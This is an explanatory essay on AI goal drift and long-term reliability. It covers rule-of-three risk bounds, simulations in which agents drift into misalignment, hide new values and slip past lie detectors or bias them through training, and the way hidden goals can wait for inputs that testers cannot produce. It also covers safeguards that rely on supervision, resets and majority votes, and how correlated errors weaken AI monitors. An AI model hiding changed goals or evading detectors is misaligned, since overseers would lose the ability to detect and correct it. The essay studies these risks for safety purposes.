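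In METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence of falling risk for any model. The results suggested rising risk for the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, but in the newer release this pattern disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. The analysis assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, which Zhao cannot confirm from the data. Rising risk might mean that errors compound during a task, or only that longer tasks are harder for an AI than the human times suggest. These results don't measure goal drift, since an agent can fail a task while still pursuing the right goal. But engineers could use the same approach to study drift by running identical copies of a system through the same history several times.

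### What a clean record proves

Engineers can calculate an upper limit on a system's risk even if it has never failed. If each trial has a probability p of failing, the chance of n trials without a failure is about e^(-pn), which is 5% when pn is about 3. A risk above 3/n would therefore produce n trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the upper 95% confidence bound and call this shortcut the rule of three.

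Winkler and colleagues illustrate the rule with a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in 167 patients. The rule puts the upper bound on its risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old agent. The absence of reactions so far therefore doesn't show that the new agent is safer. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* also warns drug-safety staff that the absence of a side effect in trials does not rule it out.

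A self-modifying AI has a 99% chance of lasting a billion modifications if the risk per modification is 10^-11. To bound the risk at that level, engineers would need 300 billion clean trials. In general, they would need 300 clean trials for every future step. They could collect them faster by running many copies, but only if the copies did not repeat the same trial.

The bound is also higher than a best estimate would be. After a million clean steps, it allows a risk of three in a million per step, which would give the system only a 5% chance of surviving a million more. If the engineers had started by treating every value of the risk as equally likely, they would put that chance at about 50%.

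Using the bound as an estimate can even make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023% on the false positive rate. If that bound is used as the rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues instead started from a beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 999, based on medical advice and what they knew of the test. They estimated the false positive rate at 1 in 14,000, which raised the chance to 5.3%.

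A starting assumption that looks pessimistic can also lead to overconfidence. Suppose engineers assume that a faulty program is equally likely to have any failure rate between 0 and 100%. They then expect it to fail half the time, which sounds cautious. But a program that unreliable would soon reveal itself, so even a short clean record would convince them that the program had no fault. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore look for the failure rate that would make the forecast worst. If P is the initial probability that the program has no fault and q is the failure rate of a faulty program, the chance of m more successes after n successes is

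(P + (1 - P)(1 - q)^(n + m)) / (P + (1 - P)(1 - q)^n)

The most troublesome q is low enough for the fault to have stayed hidden so far but high enough to cause a failure later. With P at 50%, after a year without failures, the chance of another such year at the same rate of use is at least 83%. The minimum chance of going the next hundred years without a failure is only about 52%, and it falls closer to the original 50% over longer periods. A clean record can support a forecast about as long as the record itself, but a much longer forecast depends on the initial reasons for thinking the program sound.

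A single failure reduces the probability that the program is fault-free to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because engineers normally respond by withdrawing the product, fixing it and assessing it as a new one. Engineers may not be able to do this if an AI's goals have changed and the AI resists repair.

A clean record is also evidence only about conditions like those already seen. An AI that behaved well only while it was too weak to get away with misbehaving would have a clean record, and more trials of the same kind would not expose it.

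### One-time and compounding risk

One contributor to LessWrong claimed that if running an AI for a month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, running it for five years has about a 95% chance. The contributor later retracted this because the calculation assumes an independent 5% risk each month. If the 5% is instead the probability that the AI is of a kind that would destroy the world on its first day, running it for five years is no more dangerous than running it for one month. The mistake was in how the contributor counted uncertainty, since people who agree on how likely each kind of AI is and how each kind behaves must also agree on the five-year risk.

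Some replies showed that separating chance from ignorance doesn't settle whether a risk compounds. Chance could act only once, for example if an accident of training fixed an AI's values before anyone switched it on. Risk that comes from ignorance can also compound. Suppose 1% of all possible questions would make an otherwise reliable AI fail, and nobody knows which. The set of dangerous questions is fixed, but each new question carries roughly a separate 1% risk. After 100 different questions, the chance of no failure is about 37%. Asking the same safe question 100 times would add no risk. A fixed flaw can therefore produce nearly independent failures if each step tests a different part of the system.

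In a separate exchange about how AI systems actually behave, one participant thought that the danger from a powerful AI comes once, because an AI with acceptable values would have reason to preserve them and would not acquire random new motives every day. Another replied that an AI that upgrades itself or designs a successor faces the alignment problem again each time, and can make mistakes as people do. An unfamiliar situation might also push a normally reliable AI into a state from which it cannot recover. Evidence about self-modification and unusual inputs could help settle the disagreement. The date of a failure would not be enough, because a flaw present from the start might take years to appear.

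The yearly risk could also rise. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden catastrophe with an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weaken political institutions, markets and social trust. If each disruption makes society less able to withstand the next, the danger may grow even during a long period without catastrophe.

Participants also disagreed about whether to estimate risk per second or over an AI's whole lifetime. One recommended the lifetime figure, taking into account how long the AI would run, because people probably have better intuitions about it. The contributor who had made the 5% claim defended risk per second, since people might run a dangerous system only briefly, or use the time before the risk became serious to prepare. Lifetime risk can be calculated from the risks at each second, but it doesn't show when the danger occurs. A 5% lifetime risk could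 fall entirely in the first second or be spread evenly over a thousand years. Shutting the AI down after a month would avoid almost all of the risk if it were spread over a thousand years, but none if it fell in the first second.

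## Selection among many agents

The calculations so far cover a single system, or a group in which each member keeps its own risk of drift. Developers who run thousands of agents will remove the ones that misbehave and make more copies of the ones that do well. This selection can make drift rarer, because it removes agents whose goals change easily. It can also favour agents that drift without anyone noticing.

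In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explore the second possibility, which they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, an AI system that starts out aligned, meaning it pursues the goals its designers intended, will generally become misaligned after enough modifications. This would happen even if developers selected against misalignment, as long as their measures of it were fixed and unreliable.

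They illustrate this with an imaginary agent that needs a long-term memory for research projects lasting months. As the memory grows, the agent's attitudes shift. At first it behaves strangely, and the developers retrain it. Later it hides its new values, and the developers discover them only with lie detectors (tools that look for signs of deception inside the network). They retrain the agent until the detectors find nothing, but the memory keeps growing and the drift returns. Each round of retraining corrects only the agents whose drift the detectors pick up, and the others stay in service.

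The argument for the hypothesis has two parts. First, an aligned system is in a very specific state, so random changes will tend to lead away from it. The second part comes from experience training language models. Developers often train a model to score well with a reward model, a second network that grades its answers. If the reward model stays fixed, the trained model eventually learns to give answers that score well for bad reasons, such as containing words like "wedding" and "family". Researchers therefore limit how long they train against any one reward model. Clymer and colleagues suspect that a fixed test for misalignment becomes less reliable in a similar way.

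### A population of 10,000 agents

To see how fast this might happen, Clymer and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 agents. All of them start out aligned, and each has two randomly chosen attributes. Its drift probability is the chance that it becomes misaligned at each step, which here means one round of the simulation. Its detectability is 1 if developers would recognise its misalignment and 0 if they wouldn't. Each round has three stages:

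1. Every aligned agent either stays aligned or becomes misaligned, according to its drift probability.
2. The developers remove every misaligned agent whose detectability is 1.
3. A new, aligned agent replaces each one removed. It takes its drift probability and detectability from the values present in the current population.

A misaligned agent with a detectability of 0 stays until the end, so in this model undetected drift is a permanent failure.

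Alignment declined surprisingly slowly during the simulation, and the expected drift time, the average number of rounds before an agent becomes misaligned, rose linearly. An agent with a drift probability of one in ten per round will probably drift within 20 rounds, while an agent with a probability of one in a thousand has a 98% chance of lasting that long. After t rounds, most of the agents still aligned have a drift probability below about 1/t, and they will typically last about t more rounds. Selection can't favor agents that last a thousand rounds until about a thousand rounds have passed, so the expected drift time grows in proportion to the length of the run.

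The per-step risk among the aligned agents therefore falls roughly as 1/t. About as many agents drift between rounds 20 and 40 as between rounds 10 and 20, and about as many again between rounds 40 and 80. Because some drifted agents are undetectable, the population loses a similar share of its aligned agents each time the number of rounds doubles, so alignment falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If alignment fell one percentage point per doubling, for example, it would fall ten points in the first thousand rounds and only 30 in the first billion. With a constant per-step risk, a loss of 10% in the first thousand rounds would leave practically no aligned agents by the billionth.

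The risk can't keep falling forever under these rules. New agents copy existing drift probabilities, so selection can only spread the most stable type in the original population. If the original probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest among 10,000 agents would be about one in 10,000. Once that type had taken over, the risk would stop falling, and hidden drift would keep accumulating as long as some agents were undetectable.

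The outcome also depends on how many agents are stable at the start. In the first version of the simulation, many agents had drift probabilities close to zero. When Clymer and colleagues changed the starting distribution, the expected drift time still rose linearly, but more slowly, and more undetectable misalignment built up before the risk fell. They concluded that drift might be too slow to matter or might happen very quickly, depending on how easily developers can find agents that rarely drift.

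In the simulation, the agents drift independently. In practice, selection can fill a population with descendants of a few survivors, and those descendants may share a hidden weakness and drift together.

### Corrections that weaken the detector

Developers can also change an agent through training instead of replacing it. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a network in whichever direction lowers a penalty called the loss. Clymer and colleagues studied this case with a second model that has only four adjustable numbers: capability, alignment, detector bias and detector variance.

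The loss falls when capability rises or when a detector reports more alignment. The detector's reading is

(alignment + bias) × a random factor close to 1

with a maximum of 100%. The detector variance controls how widely the random factor varies. Occasionally the loss also rewards a small decrease in alignment, in the way that a batch of training data might nudge a real model towards some unwanted tendency.

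Training can raise the detector's reading by making the model more aligned or by making the detector more biased. If a model is 80% aligned and the bias adds ten percentage points, the detector reads 90%. Suppose the detector has no random error and a nudge lowers alignment from 100% to 98%. Alignment and bias contribute equally to the reading, so if training adjusts both at the same rate, it restores one point of alignment and adds one point of bias. The detector then reads 100% again, although the model is only 99% aligned. After 50 such nudges, the model would be 50% aligned and the detector would still read 100%. Without the correction, alignment would have fallen to zero, so the correction halves the speed of drift but doesn't stop it.

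Random error in the detector adds to the bias. A noisy detector sometimes reports misalignment in a perfectly aligned model, and each false alarm leads training to increase the bias. Errors in the other direction don't offset this, because the reading can't go above 100%. The bias increased even in a run with no nudges.

The result changes if weakening the detector also makes the model less capable. A lie detector might depend on the same internal representations that the model uses to reason about its situation, so a change that misled the detector could also make the model worse at writing code. Clymer and colleagues added a small penalty for bias to represent this loss of capability, and alignment no longer fell to zero. The penalty pushes the bias back down, which exposes hidden misalignment to the detector again. If the penalty is large enough, the model stays aligned. One commenter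 on the post concluded that developers should look for detectors that an AI can evade only by becoming less capable.

Neither simulation includes measurements of real AI systems. They show what follows from their assumptions and which assumptions matter most. For instance, the population model shows that selection with a fixed, imperfect test doesn't have to lead to rapid drift. Only experiments on real systems can establish how many agents rarely drift, or how much capability a network loses when it evades a detector.

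### The case against the hypothesis

Clymer and colleagues guess that the hypothesis will prove either wrong or harmless, and they call their own argument "suspiciously general". They argue that systems drift away from alignment because alignment is a very specific state. But misalignment that a system successfully hides from every test is also a very specific state, so the same reasoning would predict drift away from it too. The argument needs some reason for drift to favour one direction.

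One candidate is the counting argument, that many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. This would support the hypothesis only if three things were true of the possible settings of a network's weights. First, the settings that produce hidden misalignment would have to greatly outnumber the aligned ones that perform equally well. Second, a path would have to connect the two regions without passing through settings that perform worse, since training would push the network back from those. Third, long training would have to carry networks into the larger region wherever they started. Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of these claims. Any loss of performance from weakening a detector bears on the second claim, because it would put a barrier between the two regions.

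They also found little sign of the predicted drift in existing models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model not trained to be honest or harmless, should have been especially prone to misalignment, yet its written reasoning appeared mostly benign. Most of the misbehaviour they had seen in other models resembled the behaviour of characters in the training text or behaviour that training had directly rewarded. In their own small experiment, further training on neutral instructions barely changed how often Llama-3-70B chose illegal ways to gain power. The same training made GPT-4o-mini more misaligned and then less so, which they could not explain. They concluded that the hypothesis is probably false of current language-model agents, but left open whether it might fit more powerful systems better. The newest model they mentioned was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

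One commenter gave another reason for doubt. If random changes damage the training that made a model well-behaved, the model will probably revert to how it behaved before that training. This might make it incoherent without giving it a new goal.

The hypothesis also assumes that developers never improve their tests. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) describes simulated populations of models, each with a set of beliefs. Every belief has an alignment signal, which is how good it looks on a test, and a true value, which is its effect on the world. Models that do well on the test leave more descendants. When signal and value were unrelated, a quarter of possible beliefs were deceptive: they looked good but did harm. By the end of the simulation, their average share was 35%. Selection on the test had removed many beliefs that looked bad,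 but among those that remained, it did not separate the harmful ones from the rest. When signal and value matched perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained.

In a more complex version of the simulation, Eicher let the tests change over time. Tests that became better at recognising true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about four percentage points compared with fixed tests. The reduction was about nine points when the tests also targeted common deceptive beliefs and models could acquire new beliefs by mutation. Targeting common deceptive beliefs without making the tests better at recognising true value or allowing mutation lowered the models' average true value. Eicher assumed that evaluators improve, so the simulation shows the benefit of better tests but doesn't show that developers could build them.

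### When the mix of goals changes but no agent does

In Eicher's basic version, every new model is an exact copy of its parent, so no model's beliefs ever change. Deceptive beliefs spread only because some models are copied more than others. The mix of goals in a population can change in the same way even if no agent's goals change.

Suppose two groups of AIs start out equal in size. One grows by 1.0% a year and the other by 1.1%. After t years, the slower group's share of the total is

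1 / (1 + (1.011/1.010)^t)

The slower group's share of the total is 48% after a century, 27% after 1,000 years and 0.005% after 10,000 years. Its probability of keeping its goals is 100% throughout, and it grows about 21,000-fold in the first 1,000 years. This may be a very good result for a group that aims to produce a certain amount of something, but after 10,000 years it is almost complete failure for one that wants its values to guide civilisation as a whole.

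Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a theorem about types that face the same random shocks. Over many generations, the logarithm of one type's size relative to another's, divided by the number of generations, approaches the difference between their average logarithmic growth rates. Chance can help the slower-growing type for a while, but any lasting difference in these rates eventually outweighs it.

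The economist Robin Hanson draws a similar conclusion in remarks that Tomasik quotes. Hanson accepts that engineers may find ways to protect an AI's values by coding them in small, separate parts, storing them redundantly and insulating them from changes elsewhere. Such an AI might drift much less than a person does. But he still expects the values of these AIs to drift as a group through competition and shifts in influence. He thinks people may one day coordinate to prevent this, but doubts they are close to being able to do so.

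Competition favours some goals over others only if the goals affect growth. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, discussed this in a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?* An AI that wants to fill the universe with happy beings and one that wants to fill it with paperclips both benefit from gathering resources first, so the former can copy any strategy the latter uses and differ only in what it finally builds. If that always works, good values have no inherent disadvantage. Carlsmith's counterexample is a locust-like agent that wants only to consume and expand. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which an agent that wanted to use the galaxy for anything else would not do. One commenter put the chance that defenders would have the advantage in such a contest at perhaps 80%. In that case, slower groups could keep what they already held.

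Competition can also favour goals that help humans. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage is a group of AI copies with the same policy, and a step is one cycle of training and deployment. Occasionally a failure strikes every copy in a lineage at once, and humans prefer to restore copies that have helped them. Suppose such failures happen in 2% of cycles, helping humans uses 10% of a copy's resources, and humans restore only the copies that have helped them. If the lineage can't restore itself, selection favours one in which 20% of the copies help humans, as insurance. But selection favours no help if the lineage can restore itself at least a fifth as well as humans can, or if humans are right less than about 86% of the time about which copies deserve to be restored.

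This insurance is valuable because the copies share a cause of failure. If the same failures struck copies independently, a lineage would lose only about 2% of its copies in each cycle. Preventing that loss would not be worth 10% of the copies' resources, assuming restoration brings back no more copies than a normal cycle would produce. Lo and Zhao also find that if humans make AIs helpful through restrictions alone, the helpfulness can erode once the restrictions end.

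### Could owners of capital keep their share?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2014 that advanced AI might make the distribution of influence far more stable. He began with a simple model in which whoever controls resources today also controls what those resources produce. If everyone reinvested everything, each set of values would keep its share of the world's resources on average. Holders who spent more would gradually lose share to more patient ones, like the group growing at 1.0% in the earlier example.

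The real economy doesn't work like this, and Christiano attributes most of the difference to the importance of people. Parents can't choose their children's values. Someone who owns 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of world income, because most income goes to wages. Governments may tax or confiscate large fortunes. Owners die, and it is hard to find managers who share their values exactly.

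If machines replaced human labour, each of these obstacles might disappear. An owner of 1% of the world's resources would own about 1% of its machine workers and receive the income they earned. New machines could have exactly the values their owner chose, and a machine manager could run the investments indefinitely. If machines gained political representation, they could resist redistribution. Christiano found this outcome plausible but "very far from certain". He also worried that the arrival of such machines might shift a large share of influence to alien values, which would then persist.

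Tomasik replied that individual shares can change a lot even if the average share stays constant. Some investors will back a company like Google, while others will back one like Pets.com, an online shop that failed. Christiano agreed that his argument implies only that shares stay constant in expectation. In an extreme case, an owner who started with a 1% share and kept taking fair gambles until they owned everything or nothing would end up with nothing 99 times out of 100. Owners could reduce this risk by investing in the whole market, but Tomasik pointed out that shares would still diverge unless everyone did the same, and that some early investments are open only to people with the right connections.

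His other reply was that the rules of ownership may not last. Nearly every political system that once looked secure has collapsed, from the dynasties of ancient Egypt to the Soviet Union. Wars and revolutions tend to hit owners with similar values together, because such people often live near one another and fight on the same side. Coalitions may also form against whoever is strongest. An owner can't avoid these losses by holding many investments that all depend on the same government.

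Tomasik finds it more troubling that the competing values might change. Medieval peasants might be horrified by modern attitudes to sex, religion and equality, and human values differ even more from those of our fish ancestors. He therefore treats radical change as the default. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if the values that ended up lasting for billions of years were those of twenty-first-century humans. Even a steady trend towards compassion may be temporary. He compares it to a trend towards longer tails that a small mammal might have noticed 50 million years ago and expected to continue.

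This history is weaker evidence about individual AIs than about competition between them. Human values changed partly because people could not copy their minds or choose their children's values, and AIs may be able to do both. Tomasik acknowledges this, but adds that people everywhere have similar brains that evolve slowly, which has helped stabilize human values, whereas engineers could alter an AI's goals and design very quickly. He expects advanced AI to speed up drift unless there are strong efforts to preserve goals.

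Competition can change the world even when nobody wants the change. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of agriculture, which arose from competitive pressure without anyone choosing it. According to Assadi, a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could each, in principle, stop such pressure from deciding the future. With a strong enough defensive advantage, the group growing at 1.0% would still shrink as a share of the total, but its faster-growing rival could not take what it already had.

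## Copies, voting and shared causes of failure

An institution with no serious rivals would still depend on its own AIs, and their goals could drift. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* makes the strongest case that the institution could prevent this for millions of years. Lukas Finnveden, the lead author, built partly on an unfinished report by Jess Riedel, and Carl Shulman contributed many of the ideas. Their argument relies on copies, because a computer can store a fact many times, repeat a calculation on separate machines, or run a whole mind a thousand times and take a vote. These methods work well when copies fail independently.

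### The case for very long stability

The argument concerns what people could do once AGI exists, and leaves open whether they will. Finnveden and his co-authors think an institution could preserve a detailed description of its goals without losing any information, and staff itself with AIs that competently pursue those goals. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years.

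States have often fallen because a ruler died, officials joined a coup or a foreign army invaded. Forethought argues that these dangers would matter much less to a world government run by AIs. The AIs would not age, and those in essential posts would share the institution's goals, so it would not rely on anyone who wanted to overthrow it. It would not need perfect stability at the outset, because it could start with enough to last a few decades and use that time to learn how to last for centuries. Its yearly risk of failure would then keep falling, which is necessary for it to have any chance of surviving indefinitely.

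Natural disasters look manageable too. Forethought cites Toby Ord's estimate that they have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If that risk stayed constant, we would expect one such catastrophe in a million years. But the estimate is for humans, and an asteroid or a supervolcano threatens the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing plants. Machines could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared.

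"AGI and Lock-In" presents the arguments about storing information and resisting outside threats as solid, but expresses less certainty that AIs would keep the intended goals. It reports no credible objection to total stability, but it can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. It expresses the most confidence about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because that civilisation could stop changing. It considers a society that stays stable for a trillion years more likely than not to be possible, unless aliens intervene.

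### Error correction in storage and computation

The simplest form of error correction is repetition. If a computer stores each bit (a single 0 or 1) five times and reads the majority, random damage has to change at least three copies to change the result. The chance that damage changes a majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. More efficient codes need less space. According to the noisy channel theorem, a long enough message needs only a fixed proportion of extra bits to make errors as rare as the designer likes, given some assumptions about how the errors depend on one another.

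Calculations are harder to protect because one wrong result feeds into everything that follows. Forethought describes a remedy that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) and that Nicholas Pippenger reviewed in 1990. The computer breaks a calculation into small parts, runs each part several times on separate hardware, and passes on the most common output.

Suppose a calculation has w operations and the designer wants the total chance of error to stay below some small number d. Each operation can then have an error chance of about d/w. If r runs of an operation reduce its error chance to about c^r, where c is a constant below 1, the designer needs

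w × c^r ≤ d, or r ≥ log(w/d) / log(1/c)

The number of runs per operation grows only with the logarithm of w, the length of the calculation. Each tenfold increase in w adds the same number of runs per operation, so the total work grows in proportion to w log w. If a single run is wrong 1% of the time, a majority of five runs is wrong about once in 100,000 times and a majority of nine about once in 82 million. The four extra runs allow the calculation to be about 800 times as long at the same total risk.

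The hardware that counts the votes can also fail. Von Neumann therefore used many vote counters, each taking its own sample of the outputs. A broken counter then spoils one line in a large bundle, and the next round of voting corrects the error.

Forethought gave no figures for storage. In the forum discussion of its summary, a reader with the username trammell asked how much extra space a petabyte of data (about eight quadrillion bits) would need to keep the chance of any error over a billion years below 1%. Finnveden replied that error correction can't save a disk that sits untouched while its magnetism fades. He assumed instead that a working civilisation would use and maintain the hardware and copy the data to new machines before the old ones failed.

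The step in his calculation is a day. He started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10^-11 per bit per day, and assumed that the computer resets every copy of a bit to the majority value once a day. With one copy, a bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years. With three copies, an error gets through only if two of them flip on the same day. That is rare enough for almost every bit to survive, but about two million bits in the petabyte would still go wrong. With five copies, the daily chance that three flip together is

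10 × (1.5 × 10^-11)^3 ≈ 3 × 10^-32

per bit, and the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

The daily reset is as important as the copies. Without it, nearly every copy would flip at some point in the billion years, and the majority vote would be no more reliable than a coin toss.

Finnveden then allowed for accidents that destroy a whole machine. If a site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any day, and the operators replace lost data within a day, then with five sites there is a 99.96% chance that at least one copy always survives. Storing five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 petabytes in total. By the same method, a trillion years would require only seven copies of each bit at each site instead of five, and six sites instead of five.

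Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that devoted 96% of its storage to redundancy would lose out to competitors. Finnveden thought this would be a serious burden if it applied to all data, but a small one if it applied only to a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers. He also suggested that random errors might more often split an institution into factions than corrupt its values without being noticed. Even an institution willing to accept drift would then have a reason to use error correction.

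All these figures assume that the losses are independent, which makes the chance of losing all five sites on the same day 10^-15, or about one in three trillion per year. Suppose there is also a one in a billion chance each year of an event that destroys all five, such as a war or a computer virus. That event is about 2,700 times as likely as five independent losses on the same day, and it alone cuts the chance of lasting a billion years to 37%. More sites would help only if the event could not reach them. Forethought regards independence as a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger disturbances. In judging how much control a dominant institution would need, it is most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a hack that would do limited damage in a decentralised world might cause worldwide problems if power were centralised.

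### Goals that change without an error

Forethought concedes that error correction can't stop a learning program from changing its goals while running exactly as written. Voting on the computation doesn't help either, because five machines that correctly run the same learning algorithm on the same data will all produce the same altered network. Finnveden added in a reply on the forum that if an AI's values were kept in a separate file, storing that file redundantly would be most of what's needed to preserve its goals.

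Forethought proposes several safeguards for AIs whose values are mixed in with everything else they learn. An institution could often reset its AIs to a state it has tested thoroughly. This leaves less time for drift, and the testers have to consider only short histories. It suits only jobs that need little context, since each reset erases what the AI has learned. For skilled work, Forethought suggests finding the smallest change to a trusted AI that would give it each skill, then testing the new version before putting it to work. This would take extensive experiments in every field. Resets also reintroduce a shared cause of failure. If the tested state has a flaw that a certain kind of document triggers, each reset restores the flaw, and every AI that starts from that state has it.

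When a job needs long experience, copies that have spent much less time on the topic could supervise the AI doing it. In Forethought's example, they would have to approve every insight or design that a research AI produces. They might not be able to tell whether each design was the best one, but they could block catastrophic ones. This would slow the work and lose some good ideas. The reasoning that changed the research AI's goal may also persuade its supervisors. To limit this risk, Forethought would have them monitor selected parts of the AI's internal activity for signs of a changed goal, without reading the argument that changed it. This requires far better tools for interpreting neural networks than were available when Forethought wrote. Forethought thinks an institution could probably develop them if it chose its AIs partly for being easy to interpret and spent heavily on analysing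 each one.

For difficult decisions, the institution could consult many fresh copies of the original AI instead of one, and give each a different summary of the case, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies could also advise on what to tell further copies, and then discuss their conclusions. Forethought expects this to greatly reduce the influence of arbitrary details, though perhaps not eliminate it. The process uses more computing power. Also, if the copies still disagree, or if less-informed copies insist that better-informed ones have gone wrong, the institution may have to settle for an option that is clearly not catastrophic but probably not the best.

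Testing can miss hidden goals because some inputs are easy for an AI to recognise but too hard for testers to produce. For example, testers may be unable to factor a sufficiently large number, but an AI given the factors can check them with one multiplication. An AI with hidden goals could behave well until it saw such an input. A very long history has the same effect, since testers can't feasibly simulate a million years of experience in advance. Forethought would supervise an AI whenever it meets a recognisably new situation. It also warns that testers may drift when they study the material that affected the AI under test. A few unaffected testers could raise the alarm and have everyone reset, but this fails if the material affects them all.

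The most drastic safeguard is to avoid dangerous inquiries. Weak AIs could recognise a troublesome argument and keep others from reading it. The institution could stop philosophical research altogether, or freeze technology and society so that no unfamiliar dilemma arose. An institution that froze technology too early would give up improvements to its own values and might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. An institution that stopped improving its AIs would have to prevent everyone else from building better ones.

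Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution with all these options could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. Most of the options that let the institution keep learning need some copies to remain sound when others fail.

### How much a majority vote helps

Let a step be one decision, and suppose that each of five copies decides wrongly 1% of the time. The majority is wrong when three or more copies are. If they fail independently, the chance of this is

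10 × 0.01^3 × 0.99^2 + 5 × 0.01^4 × 0.99 + 0.01^5 ≈ 0.00001

or about one decision in 100,000. The three terms cover three, four and five wrong votes. There are ten ways to pick the three copies that fail and five ways to pick four.

Now suppose that 5% of each copy's failures come from a cause that affects all the copies at once, such as a misleading document that they all read. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor. Each copy still fails 1% of the time, but on one decision in 2,000 (5% of 1%), every copy votes the wrong way. The other failures add less than one wrong majority in 100,000 decisions. The shared cause therefore makes a wrong majority about 50 times as likely as it would be if the copies failed independently.

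| Copies | Wrong majorities if failures are independent | Wrong majorities if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 2,000 |

Having more than five copies vote brings almost no benefit. To improve the result further, an engineer has to reduce the shared causes of failure, for instance by giving the copies different documents.

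The difference is much larger over long periods. A 99% chance of getting through a billion decisions requires a failure rate of 10^-11 per decision, which fifteen independent copies that each fail 1% of the time would comfortably meet. But if the copies share any failures, those must make up less than one in a billion of each copy's failures, because one billionth of 1% is already 10^-11. Hardly any argument about how differently two AIs were trained could justify such a small fraction, and testing for it would be as impractical as testing a single system for a risk of 10^-11.

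Copies can also fail together without a single event that affects them all, because some decisions are harder than others. Suppose that each copy has a 50% chance of being wrong on 1% of decisions and a 0.5% chance on the rest, and that the copies err independently on any given decision. The average failure rate is still about 1%, but the majority of five copies is wrong on half the hard decisions, or about one decision in 200 overall. If each copy were wrong 60% of the time on hard decisions, adding voters would make the majority wrong more often on those decisions, 68% of the time with five copies and 98% with 101.

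The practical question is how much of the failure in real systems is independent from one copy to the next.

### Measured failures in programs and language models

Software engineers faced the same question decades before language models existed. They often proposed that, for safety-critical systems, separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

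Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases, and eight failed together on two cases. Independent failures would have coincided far less often, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence. The experiment covered only one problem and one group of programmers, and a vote could still have corrected many of the errors. But it shows that writing programs separately is not enough to make their failures independent. People who start from the same specification can make mistakes on the same difficult part of it.

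AIs have more in common than those programmers did, because developers train many language models on overlapping text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models that shared a developer or a basic design tended to share errors. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

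The 60% is the chance that two models agree when both are wrong. It can't replace the 5% in the voting calculation, which needs the share of failures that affect all the voters. The errors were also made on test questions and job applications, and models might share mistakes about facts without sharing a tendency to drift. Still, the finding about accurate models is discouraging, because an institution would want its most capable AIs to check one another.

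*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. A supervisor of this kind is least useful for catching errors that it would make itself, which are the errors the institution most needs it to catch.

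Forethought's voters would probably be more alike than the models in these studies, since they would begin as copies of one AI and differ only in what they had read. An institution could instead use AIs with different designs, but it would have to give each design the right goals separately, and a mistake with any of them would put a disloyal voter on the panel.

### Splitting one agent into many

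The same idea came up for whole agents in a LessWrong discussion. One participant had argued that an AGI's failures would accumulate until they became lethal to humans. Another asked why an agent with a fixed yearly chance of going wrong couldn't split itself into several roughly uncorrelated agents, each controlling a share of the resources. If one went wrong, the others could fight and contain it. The proposer compared this to a democracy, where one person who goes mad can't ruin the country the way a mad dictator could.

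If five agents each have an independent 1% chance of drifting each year, the chance that three or more drift in the same year is about one in 100,000. If the sound agents replace any drifted one by the end of the year, the group has a 99.9% chance of going a century without a drifted majority, compared with a 37% chance that a single agent goes a century without drifting.

Replacing drifted agents is essential. If they stay in place, each of the five has only a 37% chance of still being sound after a century, and the chance that at least three are sound is 26%, so the group would do worse than a single agent. Splitting control delays failure at first, but once most of the agents have drifted, they control the outcome.

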